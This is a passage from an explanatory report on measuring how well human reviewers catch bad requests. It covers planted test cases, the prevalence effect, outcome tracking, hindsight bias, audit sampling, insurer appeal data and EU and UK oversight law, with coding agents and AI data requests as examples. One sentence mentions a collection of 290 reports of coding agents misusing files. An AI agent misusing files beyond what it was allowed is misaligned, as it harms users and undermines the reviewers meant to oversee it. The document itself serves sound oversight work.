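A clerk who sees one planted bad request per working day takes ten weeks to see 50. Checking whether the clerk has got worse takes another ten weeks. Even then, a fall in the clerk's catch rate from 80% on the first 50 to 60% on the next 50 is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. A team of ten clerks sees 50 planted requests in a week, so a manager can track the team's catch rate from month to month but needs much longer to judge individuals.

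The team's score can hide a weak reviewer. If nine clerks catch 85% of the planted cases and the tenth catches 35%, the team averages 80%. The team's margin of error is also too narrow if all ten clerks see the same few cases, because one unusually easy case raises everybody's score.

Pass marks need care because a clerk can miss one through bad luck alone. If a manager requires at least 15 catches out of 20 each month, a clerk whose true catch rate is 80% will fall short about one month in five.

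### Threat images at airports

Airports have used planted cases for many years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. When the security officer (the screener) reports the threat, the system reveals that it was a test. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score have to retrain and pass an image test before they resume work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

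At one European airport, screeners found 88% of the projected threats. Researchers asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images were. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, after adjustment for the extra missed images that the researchers had deliberately included. Some threats seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat inside a bag.

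Since unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, the 88% probably overstates the share of real threats the screeners would find. The scores may still help compare screeners, because those who do better on projected images also do better on a separate certification test.

### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by adding errors to papers. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%. *The Peer Review Process* summarises an earlier study, from 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper. No reviewer found more than five.

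These figures measure the share of planted errors found, not the share of bad papers caught. A journal reviewer who finds two fatal errors may recommend rejection and stop looking, which is the right decision but earns a low score. A reviewer with an independent one-in-three chance of spotting each error would find at least one of nine errors 1 − (2/3)⁹ = 97% of the time, but would catch a paper's only error just 33% of the time. A fraudulent invoice may have just one fault, so testing a clerk with a planted invoice that has several would overstate how well they detect fraud.

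### Permission requests with unnecessary data

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used planted cases to study how people approve AI agents' requests for personal data. They recruited 205 people in the United States and removed two for invalid responses. Each participant made 20 decisions about what an imaginary assistant could share with outside tools, such as a travel-booking service. In 5 of the 20, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. Every decision carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data.

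Participants also had to select the data they thought each task required, so the researchers could separate people who didn't recognise an unnecessary request from those who recognised it and approved it anyway.

| Data actually needed | Participant thought it was needed | Shared, once or always |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

When participants wrongly thought the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time, and in 30% of cases they chose "always share". Better information about what the task needs might have prevented many of these approvals. But participants also shared 38% of the data they had correctly judged unnecessary.

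Not all of this sharing was necessarily bad. The researchers decided which data each task needed, and a participant might reasonably not mind sharing the name of an online workspace, which people shared unnecessarily in 89% of cases. Participants could also have been more relaxed because no real data was at stake, but the researchers had asked them about privacy at the start to make them more cautious. One decision in four contained unnecessary data, and planting that many cases can affect how carefully people look.

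### The prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose about fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1% (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*).

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before they reported one. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in how much evidence people required, so publication bias may have exaggerated the effect.

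A reviewer can miss more bad requests without becoming less able to tell them from good ones. Suppose a reviewer judges how suspicious each request is, on a scale where good requests average 0 and bad ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the reviewer rejects everything above 1, they catch 84% of bad requests and wrongly reject 16% of good ones. If bad requests then become rare and the reviewer raises the threshold to 1.8, they catch 58% and wrongly reject 4%. A test in which half the cases are bad could lead the reviewer to lower the threshold to 1 again and catch 84%, even though they catch only 58% at work.

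Most of this research concerns searching images, but the effect also appears in a task closer to approval. Weatherford et al. (2021) describe an experiment in which untrained people compared a face with an identity card. They were more likely to accept a fake card when 10% of the cards were fake than when fakes were more common. Professionals are affected too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that newly trained US airport screeners found threats better when threats were frequent.

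The effect isn't universal. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who missed a rare target had often seen it but pressed the usual button out of habit. Letting them correct their last answer removed many of these errors, though the effect has been harder to reduce in more difficult searches. An approval loop could give reviewers a few seconds to withdraw an approval before the action runs. This wouldn't help reviewers whose attention has drifted, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider the main cause of missed rare targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

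### Planting cases to keep reviewers alert

If reviewers miss bad requests because they rarely see any, planted cases might improve their work as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and pointed out the letter after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and still rarely reported a T that wasn't there.

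In a later experiment, planted displays raised detection of ordinary targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, averaged over students who did and didn't receive feedback. Planting seems to have produced most of the gain by making students think targets were more common. Feedback may still be useful for targets that appear only occasionally, because without it, a student who misses a planted target won't know it was there.

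Feedback on every ordinary request could make reviewers more likely to miss bad ones. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering that a target was "absent" in studies that gave feedback after every trial, probably because people kept learning that there had been nothing to find. Reviewers should therefore get immediate feedback on planted cases, but not a message each time they approve a harmless request.

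Outside the laboratory, the evidence is less clear. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted threat images, compared with airports that hadn't. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

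The number of planted cases is another difficulty. Becker's students saw one for every five ordinary displays. At that rate, a reviewer with 120 requests a day would also get 24 planted cases. At four minutes each, these would take 96 of the day's 300 reviewing minutes. One planted case a day is enough to measure a team's catch rate, but there is little reason to expect it to make anyone more alert. An organisation that wants more vigilance could use the higher rate only for a few kinds of request where a miss would be disastrous.

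### Objections to planted cases

#### Reviewers learn to recognise them

Airport screeners recognise some planted threat images because they look artificial. This inflates their scores, and Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that, worse, screeners could start looking for signs of a test instead of weapons. Someone reviewing a coding agent's commands might likewise learn that the planted ones always lack the agent's usual explanation.

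To find out whether reviewers can recognise planted cases, an auditor can show them a mixture of planted cases and genuine rejected requests and ask which were tests. If reviewers do better than guessing, the planted cases need rewriting. Reviewers will also tell each other about memorable cases, so the organisation should retire each one after a few uses.

#### Trust suffers

Secret tests can make reviewers feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The organisation can tell them in advance that planted cases exist, roughly how often they appear and who will see the scores, without revealing which requests are tests. A reviewer who misses a planted case should get an explanation of what was wrong with it. Punishing a single miss would be unfair and would damage trust, since even a reviewer who catches 80% of planted cases misses one in five. Realistic cases also help. Riz à Porta and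 colleagues expect screeners to take their scores more seriously if fewer images look wrong.

If real bad requests are very rare, frequent tests create another risk, which is that reviewers may assume any bad request they catch is a test. Suppose a clerk sees one planted fraud each working day and one real fraud a month. About 20 of every 21 frauds the clerk notices will be tests, so the clerk may reject the real one without reporting it. Immediate disclosure solves this problem, provided that clerks know to report any rejected request the software doesn't identify as a test, because that request was real.

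#### They cover only faults that somebody imagined

A clerk can catch every planted change of bank account and still miss a kind of fraud that nobody thought to plant. The planted cases may not make the clerk better at finding that other kind. In another of Becker's experiments, students searched for both Ts and Os, but some of them saw only one of the letters in the planted displays. They became better at finding that letter but showed no improvement on the other.

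Reviewers can also miss rare kinds of fault when the planted cases are varied. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An organisation can't plant every possible fault often enough to prevent this, but it can add new kinds from its own incidents, harms discovered after approval and public collections such as the 290 reports of coding agents misusing files.

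The overall score also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a clerk catches 90% of wrong amounts and 40% of fraudulent bank accounts. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 65%. If nine in ten real bad requests involve fraudulent bank accounts and the rest involve wrong amounts, the clerk catches 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45% of them at work. The organisation should therefore report a separate score for each kind of fault, and combine them only if it has evidence of how common each kind is.

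## Tracking what happens after approval

Planted cases can measure a team's catch rate within weeks, but only for faults that somebody thought to plant. Outcome tracking can reveal other faults, for example when a supplier reports a missing payment, a developer has to undo a change or a patient wins an appeal. It is slower than planting cases, and the results are easy to misread.

### Setting up the record

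Tracking has to start before anything goes wrong, because nobody can reconstruct months later what a reviewer saw on the screen.

1. Give each approval an identifier that stays with the action. A payment can carry it in the reference field and a code change in its description. Otherwise, a clerk who discovers a wrong payment in May may not be able to find the approval from March.
2. Define a bad outcome in advance. It can be a reversal, an incident, a justified complaint or a successful appeal. The definition should leave out reversals for unrelated reasons, such as a cancelled project.
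3. Fix how long to follow each approval.
4. Link each bad outcome to the reviewer, the conditions and the information shown. The conditions include the number of requests that day and any deadline. The software should save a copy of the screen, because the files behind it may change.
5. Ask a second reader, qualified for that kind of case, whether the fault was visible at the time.

The observation period has to be the same for every approval. Suppose half of a company's payment errors come to light within 30 days and 90% within 180. If the company compares January's approvals with June's on 30 June, June will look better only because its errors have had less time to surface. If the company instead counts the errors found within 90 days of each approval, it has to wait until the end of September for June's figure.

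The second reader's answer determines what needs fixing. If the fault was visible on the reviewer's screen, the auditor should look at the reviewer's workload, time, independence and competence. If the fault was visible only in a file that nobody showed the reviewer, the approval was still bad, but the problem was that the screen left it out. If nobody could have known about the fault, the approval was sound and the outcome was bad luck.

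### Hiding the outcome from the second reader

A second reader who knows that a payment went to a fraudster will find the warning signs more obvious than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Outcome bias is the related tendency to judge a decision by its result.

*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured outcome bias and hindsight bias among 191 Dutch doctors. The doctors rated the care in four written cases. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned them to read about a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of doctors who didn't know the outcome called the care adequate, compared with 44% of those who read that it had ended badly. Doctors who read about the bad outcome also put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those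 who didn't know the outcome.

A good outcome can also lead reviewers to excuse poor work. In a chest pain case with poor care, 24% of doctors called the care adequate when told the patient did well, compared with 8% when not told the outcome. The outcome made no measurable difference in a headache case with excellent care, so the bias may matter less when a decision was clearly sound.

Supervisors show the same bias when they assess trainees. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues had 62 supervisors score trainee doctors who had overlooked a possible diagnosis. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the same oversight led to harm. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so whether the same reasoning passed, on average, depended on the patient's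 outcome.

The second reader should therefore see the request as the reviewer saw it, without the outcome, and decide whether to approve it. The auditor should also mix in a similar number of approvals with no known problem, because a reader who receives only cases that went wrong will soon realise it. Reviewing these can also expose approvals that were bad but did no harm, which is one reason Plaum and colleagues favour evaluating cases whatever their outcome.

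### Rejected requests have no outcome

A lender can learn whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses this example to explain selective labels, the problem that a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. In an approval loop, a reviewer who rejects every unfamiliar command will have few bad outcomes, and the outcome data won't show how many of the rejected commands were safe.

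An analyst can try to fill the gap by looking at similar requests that reviewers approved, but only if there are some. If every reviewer rejects every command that deletes a backup, there are no approved deletions to compare. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew.

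The record often lacks information that the reviewer had. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this problem for decision-makers such as judges. A clerk, for example, may have rejected one of two invoices with identical records because the supplier sounded evasive on the phone. The outcome of the approved invoice would then be a poor guide to how the rejected one would have turned out.

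Differences between reviewers can reveal some of the wrongful rejections. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 requests each to a strict reviewer and a lenient one. The strict reviewer approves 900, of which 9 go wrong. The lenient reviewer approves 950, of which 19 go wrong. If the lenient reviewer would approve everything the strict one would, plus 50 more, then about 10 of those 50 would go wrong and 40 would not. So about 40 of the strict reviewer's 100 rejections were probably wrongful, plus any among the 50 that both reviewers would reject.

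The comparison gives no information about those 50, and real reviewers rarely differ only in strictness. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach formally and finds that an exact answer requires overly strong assumptions. A more direct method is to give a second reader a random sample of rejections. For coding agents, a developer can also run some rejected commands on an isolated copy of the files and see what they do.

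### Luck and difficult cases

Bad outcomes are usually too rare to use for ranking individual reviewers. Suppose 20 equally good clerks each approve 1,000 payments, and each payment has a 0.2% chance of going wrong. The clerks will average two bad outcomes each, but by chance alone, about three of the 20 will have none and about one will have five or more.

Reviewers also look worse if they take the harder cases. In this invented example, an expert handles most of the database changes:

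| Approved changes | Expert | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes that went wrong | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |
| Database changes that went wrong | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 8 of 100 (8.0%) |
| All changes that went wrong | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 14 of 500 (2.8%) |

The expert's rate is lower for both kinds of change but higher overall. To compare the reviewers fairly, the auditor can calculate what each one's rate would be with an equal mix of the two kinds. The expert's would be (1.0 + 4.0) ÷ 2 = 2.5% and the colleague's (1.5 + 8.0) ÷ 2 = 4.75%. This corrects only for differences that the log records, so the comparison will still be unfair to the expert if they also get the most difficult database changes.

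### Auditing a sample of approvals

Many bad approvals never cause a visible problem, so the organisation also needs to recheck some that seem to have gone well. Suppose reviewers have approved 5,000 requests, 10 of them (0.2%) wrongly, and an auditor has time to have a second reader recheck 200. If the auditor picks the 200 at random, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.998²⁰⁰ = 0.67, so about two audits in three would find nothing. A clean result would also prove little, since up to 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5% of the approvals, or 75 of them, could still be bad.

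The auditor can find more bad approvals by sampling more heavily from suspect ones. These might include approvals made in less than the minimum review time, approvals of new bank accounts where the reviewer never opened the supplier's record, and approvals of requests the reviewer had first rejected. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 approvals are suspect, and they contain 8 of the 10 bad ones.

| Rechecked from the 500 suspect approvals | Rechecked from the other 4,500 | Chance of finding at least one bad approval | Bad approvals possible among the 4,500 if their sample is clean |
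|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 (random audit) | About 180 | 33% | Up to 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 84% | Up to 135 |
| 150 | 50 | 94% | Up to 270 |

If the auditor rechecks 150 of the 500, each of the 8 bad approvals in that group of 500 has a 70% chance of being left out of the sample. Each of the other 2 has a 98.9% chance. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.7⁸ × 0.989² = 0.06.

The auditor must then weight the result, because suspect approvals make up a far larger share of the sample than of the log. Suppose the second reader finds 3 bad approvals among the 150 suspect ones and none among the 50 others. Each suspect approval in the sample represents 500 ÷ 150 = 3.33 approvals in the log, and each of the others represents 4,500 ÷ 50 = 90. The estimated total is 3 × 3.33 + 0 × 90 = 10 bad approvals, or 0.2% of all approvals. Without weighting, the estimate would be 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%, more than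 seven times as high.

The weighted estimate is fragile because finding just one bad approval among the 50 would have raised it from 10 to 100. Sampling suspect cases heavily is good for finding bad approvals to learn from, while a more even split gives a steadier estimate of how many there are. Either way, the auditor has to include some approvals that nobody suspects, or the audit will miss bad approvals that the definition of "suspect" doesn't cover.

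### A software company that doubled its output

Software teams can use reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, as a ready-made measure of outcomes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year with the help of AI, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it adds it to the shared code.

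By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
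| Developers merged it | 91% | 85% |

The merge rate declined slightly, though the researchers describe it as essentially flat. Reverts also fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. So people were reviewing less, and less thoroughly, but developers didn't have to undo a larger proportion of changes.

The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, as He and colleagues interpret it. If reviewers had been stopping many obviously broken changes and nothing had replaced that check, reverts should have risen. But the rate doesn't measure how well people reviewed, because it depends on how many submitted changes are bad, how many of those the reviewers catch, and how many of the rest somebody notices and undoes. Suppose 4% of submitted changes are bad and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 1.6% of submitted changes are bad and get through. If better AI tools cut the share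 of bad changes to 2% while the catch rate falls to 20%, the figure is still 1.6%, so the revert rate can stay flat even though the reviewers have become much worse.

Automated reviewers may also have caught some of what people missed, and developers often repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6-fold, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold. The data don't show whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, so there was no sign of hurried repairs. But slow damage, such as an undiscovered security hole or code that becomes harder to maintain, would not show up in either measure.

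Reviewers have been commenting less elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined software projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code or less careful reading, so this measure also needs a second reader to interpret it.

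### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Appeals can show whether an insurer's denials were right. Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must agree to pay before a patient receives a treatment. If the insurer's reviewer signs a denial they should not have signed, that counts as a bad approval, even if the reviewer has the right specialty.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports the latest figures in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Six of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the standard (non-urgent) denials that patients or their doctors appealed in 2025. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received. The latest figures on that are for 2024, in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations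 in 2024* (2026). Insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed.

The fall from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that denials improved, because the 2024 figure covers more insurers and counts partial reversals.

#### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

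In 2024, 11.5% of insurers' denials were appealed, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, or 9.3% of all denials. If every unappealed denial was correct, 9.3% of denials were wrong, and if every unappealed denial was wrong, the total rises to 97.8% (9.3% + 88.5%). Neither extreme is plausible, but the appeals alone can't narrow the range. Even 9.3% isn't a firm minimum, because some appeals succeed only after the doctor sends a document missing from the original request.

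Appealed denials are unlikely to be typical. Patients have more reason to appeal if the treatment is expensive, their case is strong or their doctor is willing to do the paperwork. In 2024, the share of denials that patients appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

Overturn rates also vary by treatment. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. The overturn rates were 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

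The appeals process can also affect the rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that this encourages insurers to look more closely at the first appeal. This might help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, while insurers overturned 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in federal insurance marketplace plans, which have no such automatic review.

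#### What a random sample found

Estimating how many denials were wrong requires examining denials that nobody appealed. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this for 15 large insurers. Investigators drew a random sample, stratified by insurer size, of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from one week in June 2019, then excluded 70 unsuitable cases. Coding experts checked each remaining case against Medicare's rules, and doctors read the medical records where necessary. If a doctor judged that the patient needed the treatment, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the case counted as a wrong denial.

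After weighting, the investigators estimated that 13% of the prior authorization denials met Medicare's coverage rules, or about 1,631 of the 12,273 issued that week. The panel guarded against wrongly faulting insurers, but it generally didn't recheck cases in which the first doctor had agreed with the insurer, so it may have missed some wrong denials. The inspector general also couldn't determine whether all these denials broke the rules, because the guidance on insurers' own medical criteria was unclear.

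An earlier study by the same office found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed in 2014 to 2016. The two figures cover different years, and the earlier one includes payment denials, but both can easily be right. For example, an insurer might issue 1,000 denials, of which 130 are wrong, and patients might appeal 92 of the wrong ones and 23 of the correct ones. If every appeal reaches the right result, the insurer overturns 92 of the 115 appealed denials, or 80%, even though only 13% of all its denials were wrong.

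An insurer can still use its overturn rate to decide which denials to review. If the rate for one treatment is 95%, the insurer has good reason to have someone read a random sample of denials for that treatment, including those that nobody appealed.

### Returning the results to reviewers

Most reviewers never learn what happened to the requests they approved, so they can't correct their own habits. A monthly session with the auditor can fix this. The auditor shows the reviewer the saved screen from an old case and asks for a fresh decision before revealing the outcome and the second reader's opinion. Revealing the outcome first would invite hindsight bias. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* warns that people who know how a case ended may offer unfounded causes for it. The session should include difficult cases that the reviewer was right to approve, or the reviewer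 will learn only to be more suspicious.

Telling managers to discuss the reasoning instead of the result doesn't remove outcome bias. In the study by van Sassen and colleagues, about 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's reasoning, but the supervisors still made more negative comments when the patient had come to harm. A manager should write down an assessment before learning the outcome.

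Some results should go to the people who set the reviewers' schedules and design their screens. For example, if 6 of 10 bad approvals happened on days with more than 100 requests, the workload may be to blame, but the auditor first has to check what share of all approvals happened on those days. If it was also 60%, the rate of bad approvals was no higher on busy days than on other days.

#### Why punishing bad outcomes backfires

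Punishing reviewers whenever an approval turns out badly gives them a reason to reject almost everything. In the earlier model of a clerk's own interests, the clerk refuses when the chance that a request is bad exceeds R ÷ (R + B), where *R* is the trouble for refusing a good request and *B* is the blame for approving a bad one. If punishment makes *B* 99 times as large as *R*, the clerk refuses any request with more than a 1% chance of being bad.

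Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests each have a 2% chance of being bad, and the other 700 are safe. The clerk rejects all 300, which stops about 6 bad requests and blocks about 294 good ones. If a bad approval costs the company $5,000 and a wrongful rejection costs $200, the clerk has prevented $30,000 in losses at a cost of $58,800. The outcome record still looks perfect, because rejected requests have no outcomes. Rejecting all 300 would be worthwhile if a wrongful rejection cost only $40, but the clerk would do it at either cost.

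This argument is based on reasoning about incentives rather than an experiment with punished reviewers, and some reviewers might respond to punishment by being more careful. Others could avoid difficult cases or keep quiet about an approval they later regret, which would delay discovery of the mistake. A manager can reduce the incentive to reject everything by having the second reader judge a sample of each reviewer's rejections as well as approvals. In the example, a sample of 50 of the clerk's 300 rejections would contain about 49 requests that should have been approved.

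## Auditing an approval step and acting on the result

A reviewer with no reversed approvals may be careful, lucky or unwilling to approve anything unfamiliar. Review times and results on planted cases are similarly ambiguous. But few explanations fit all the measures, so an auditor learns more by looking at the measures together.

### Five reviewers compared

The figures below are invented. Five clerks at one company review payments. Over six months, each clerk approved about 10,000 payments, or roughly 80 per working day, and saw 120 planted bad requests: 40 in the first two hours of a shift, 40 in the last two hours, and 40 in the half hour before the bank's midday cut-off. The two columns on the right cover one kind of genuine request, invoices that exceed the amount ordered. Each clerk received 100 of these from staff and 50 from directors.

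| Clerk | Median review time | Caught early in shift | Caught late in shift | Caught near cut-off | Reversals | Approved for staff | Approved for directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50 seconds | 90% | 90% | 85% | 2 | 38% | 40% |
| Owen | 280 seconds | 35% | 30% | 35% | 12 | 61% | 64% |
| Petra | 170 seconds | 85% | 50% | 80% | 6 | 43% | 40% |
| Samir | 165 seconds | 85% | 85% | 45% | 6 | 41% | 46% |
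| Joan | 175 seconds | 85% | 85% | 80% | 4 | 42% | 78% |

Petra and Samir each caught 86 of the 120 planted cases (72%) and had 6 reversals. An auditor who saw only those totals would treat them alike, although they probably need different remedies.

Ruth is by far the fastest reviewer and misses the fewest planted cases, which suggests expertise. A manager who warned everyone with short review times would have warned the reviewer with the best results. But Ruth may have learned to recognise planted cases, perhaps because they always come from suppliers she has never heard of. To check, the auditor can have someone new write planted cases based on real frauds, and ask a peer to recheck some of her fastest approvals. If she catches the new cases and the peer agrees with her approvals, she is good at the job.

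Owen takes the longest and catches only a third of the faults, so he probably can't recognise them. He may instead open requests and then do something else, in which case he reads for much less than 280 seconds. To find out which, the auditor can give him new cases in a quiet room with no other work. If he still misses most of the faults, he lacks the knowledge. If he catches them, his interruptions need attention. The screen is an unlikely cause because his colleagues use the same one. If all five clerks had Owen's results, the screen would be the first thing to check.

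Petra's catch rate falls from 85% to 50% late in the shift. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 16 to 54 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Overload would produce this pattern, but so would a long shift, since someone who starts work at six may be tired by two o'clock even if she has seen few requests. The company can test this by halving her requests on randomly chosen days while keeping her hours the same. If her late catch rate recovers on those days, the load was the problem. Otherwise, a shorter shift would help more.

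Samir does well except just before the cut-off, which suggests time pressure. The cases planted then might also have been harder, for instance if their writer saved the most convincing forgeries for urgent requests. Assigning cases to times at random removes that possibility. If he also takes 60 seconds per review near the cut-off instead of his usual 165, he is hurrying. If the cut-off came at the end of the shift, his pattern would look the same as Petra's, and the auditor would have to move the cut-off on some days to tell the two apart.

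Joan approves 78% of the directors' oversized invoices and 42% of the staff's. She may be deferring to rank, or the directors may attach better explanations. A peer can check by reviewing both groups again with the names hidden. The company can also plant the same faulty invoice twice, once under an assistant's name and once under the name of a director who has agreed to it. If the existing planted cases all carried the names of junior staff, Joan's good score on them doesn't show that she would reject a faulty invoice from a director.

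The auditor makes three comparisons for each of five clerks (late against early, cut-off against early, and directors against staff), or 15 in all. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 false alarms on average. A pattern in one clerk's figures should therefore reappear in the next round before anyone acts on it. A pattern shared by four of the five clerks is more convincing, and it points to the schedule or the office rather than the individual clerk.

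### Legal tests of human oversight

An organisation may also have to show a regulator that its reviewers are more than a formality. Legal texts differ in which of the four causes (overload, time pressure, authority pressure and lack of competence) they address and in how much proof they require.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but a coding agent that needs approval to run tests would not normally count as high-risk.

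These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither article mentions workload or review time, although "support" could include both. Users must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but neither article requires them to show that their reviewers catch anything.

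Reviewers may also have formal authority to reject a recommendation but be unable to use it in practice. The EDPS paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), describes Polish job centres that used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this, and the advisers had too much work and too little training.

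The paper covers all four causes and recommends regular external audits, including checks on whether reviewers have enough time. It states that it offers no legal interpretation, so an organisation can use it as a checklist but not as a legal standard.

#### The British test

British data protection law counts a decision about a person as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If the decision has significant effects, such as refusing someone credit, the organisation must provide extra safeguards. The same definition appears in the rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), and has applied there in full since 5 February 2026.

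The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, explains the test in draft guidance from March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system
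- take the relevant data into account

A person should review every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved. The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) will inform a statutory code of practice.

The five criteria cover authority and competence but omit workload and deadlines. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* partly fills this gap with its findings on recruitment. Many employers said that their hiring managers made the decisions and software only supported them, but couldn't consistently show how they had stopped managers from relying too heavily on the software's scores when there were many applications. In one case, a manager had been trained to review every candidate but only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them.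 The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. Candidates marked green in the same round had a proper review.

The regulator came closer to demanding evidence of good reviewing in 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's position that reviewers must be confident they won't suffer for overriding a system, and that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output.

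#### The Dutch test

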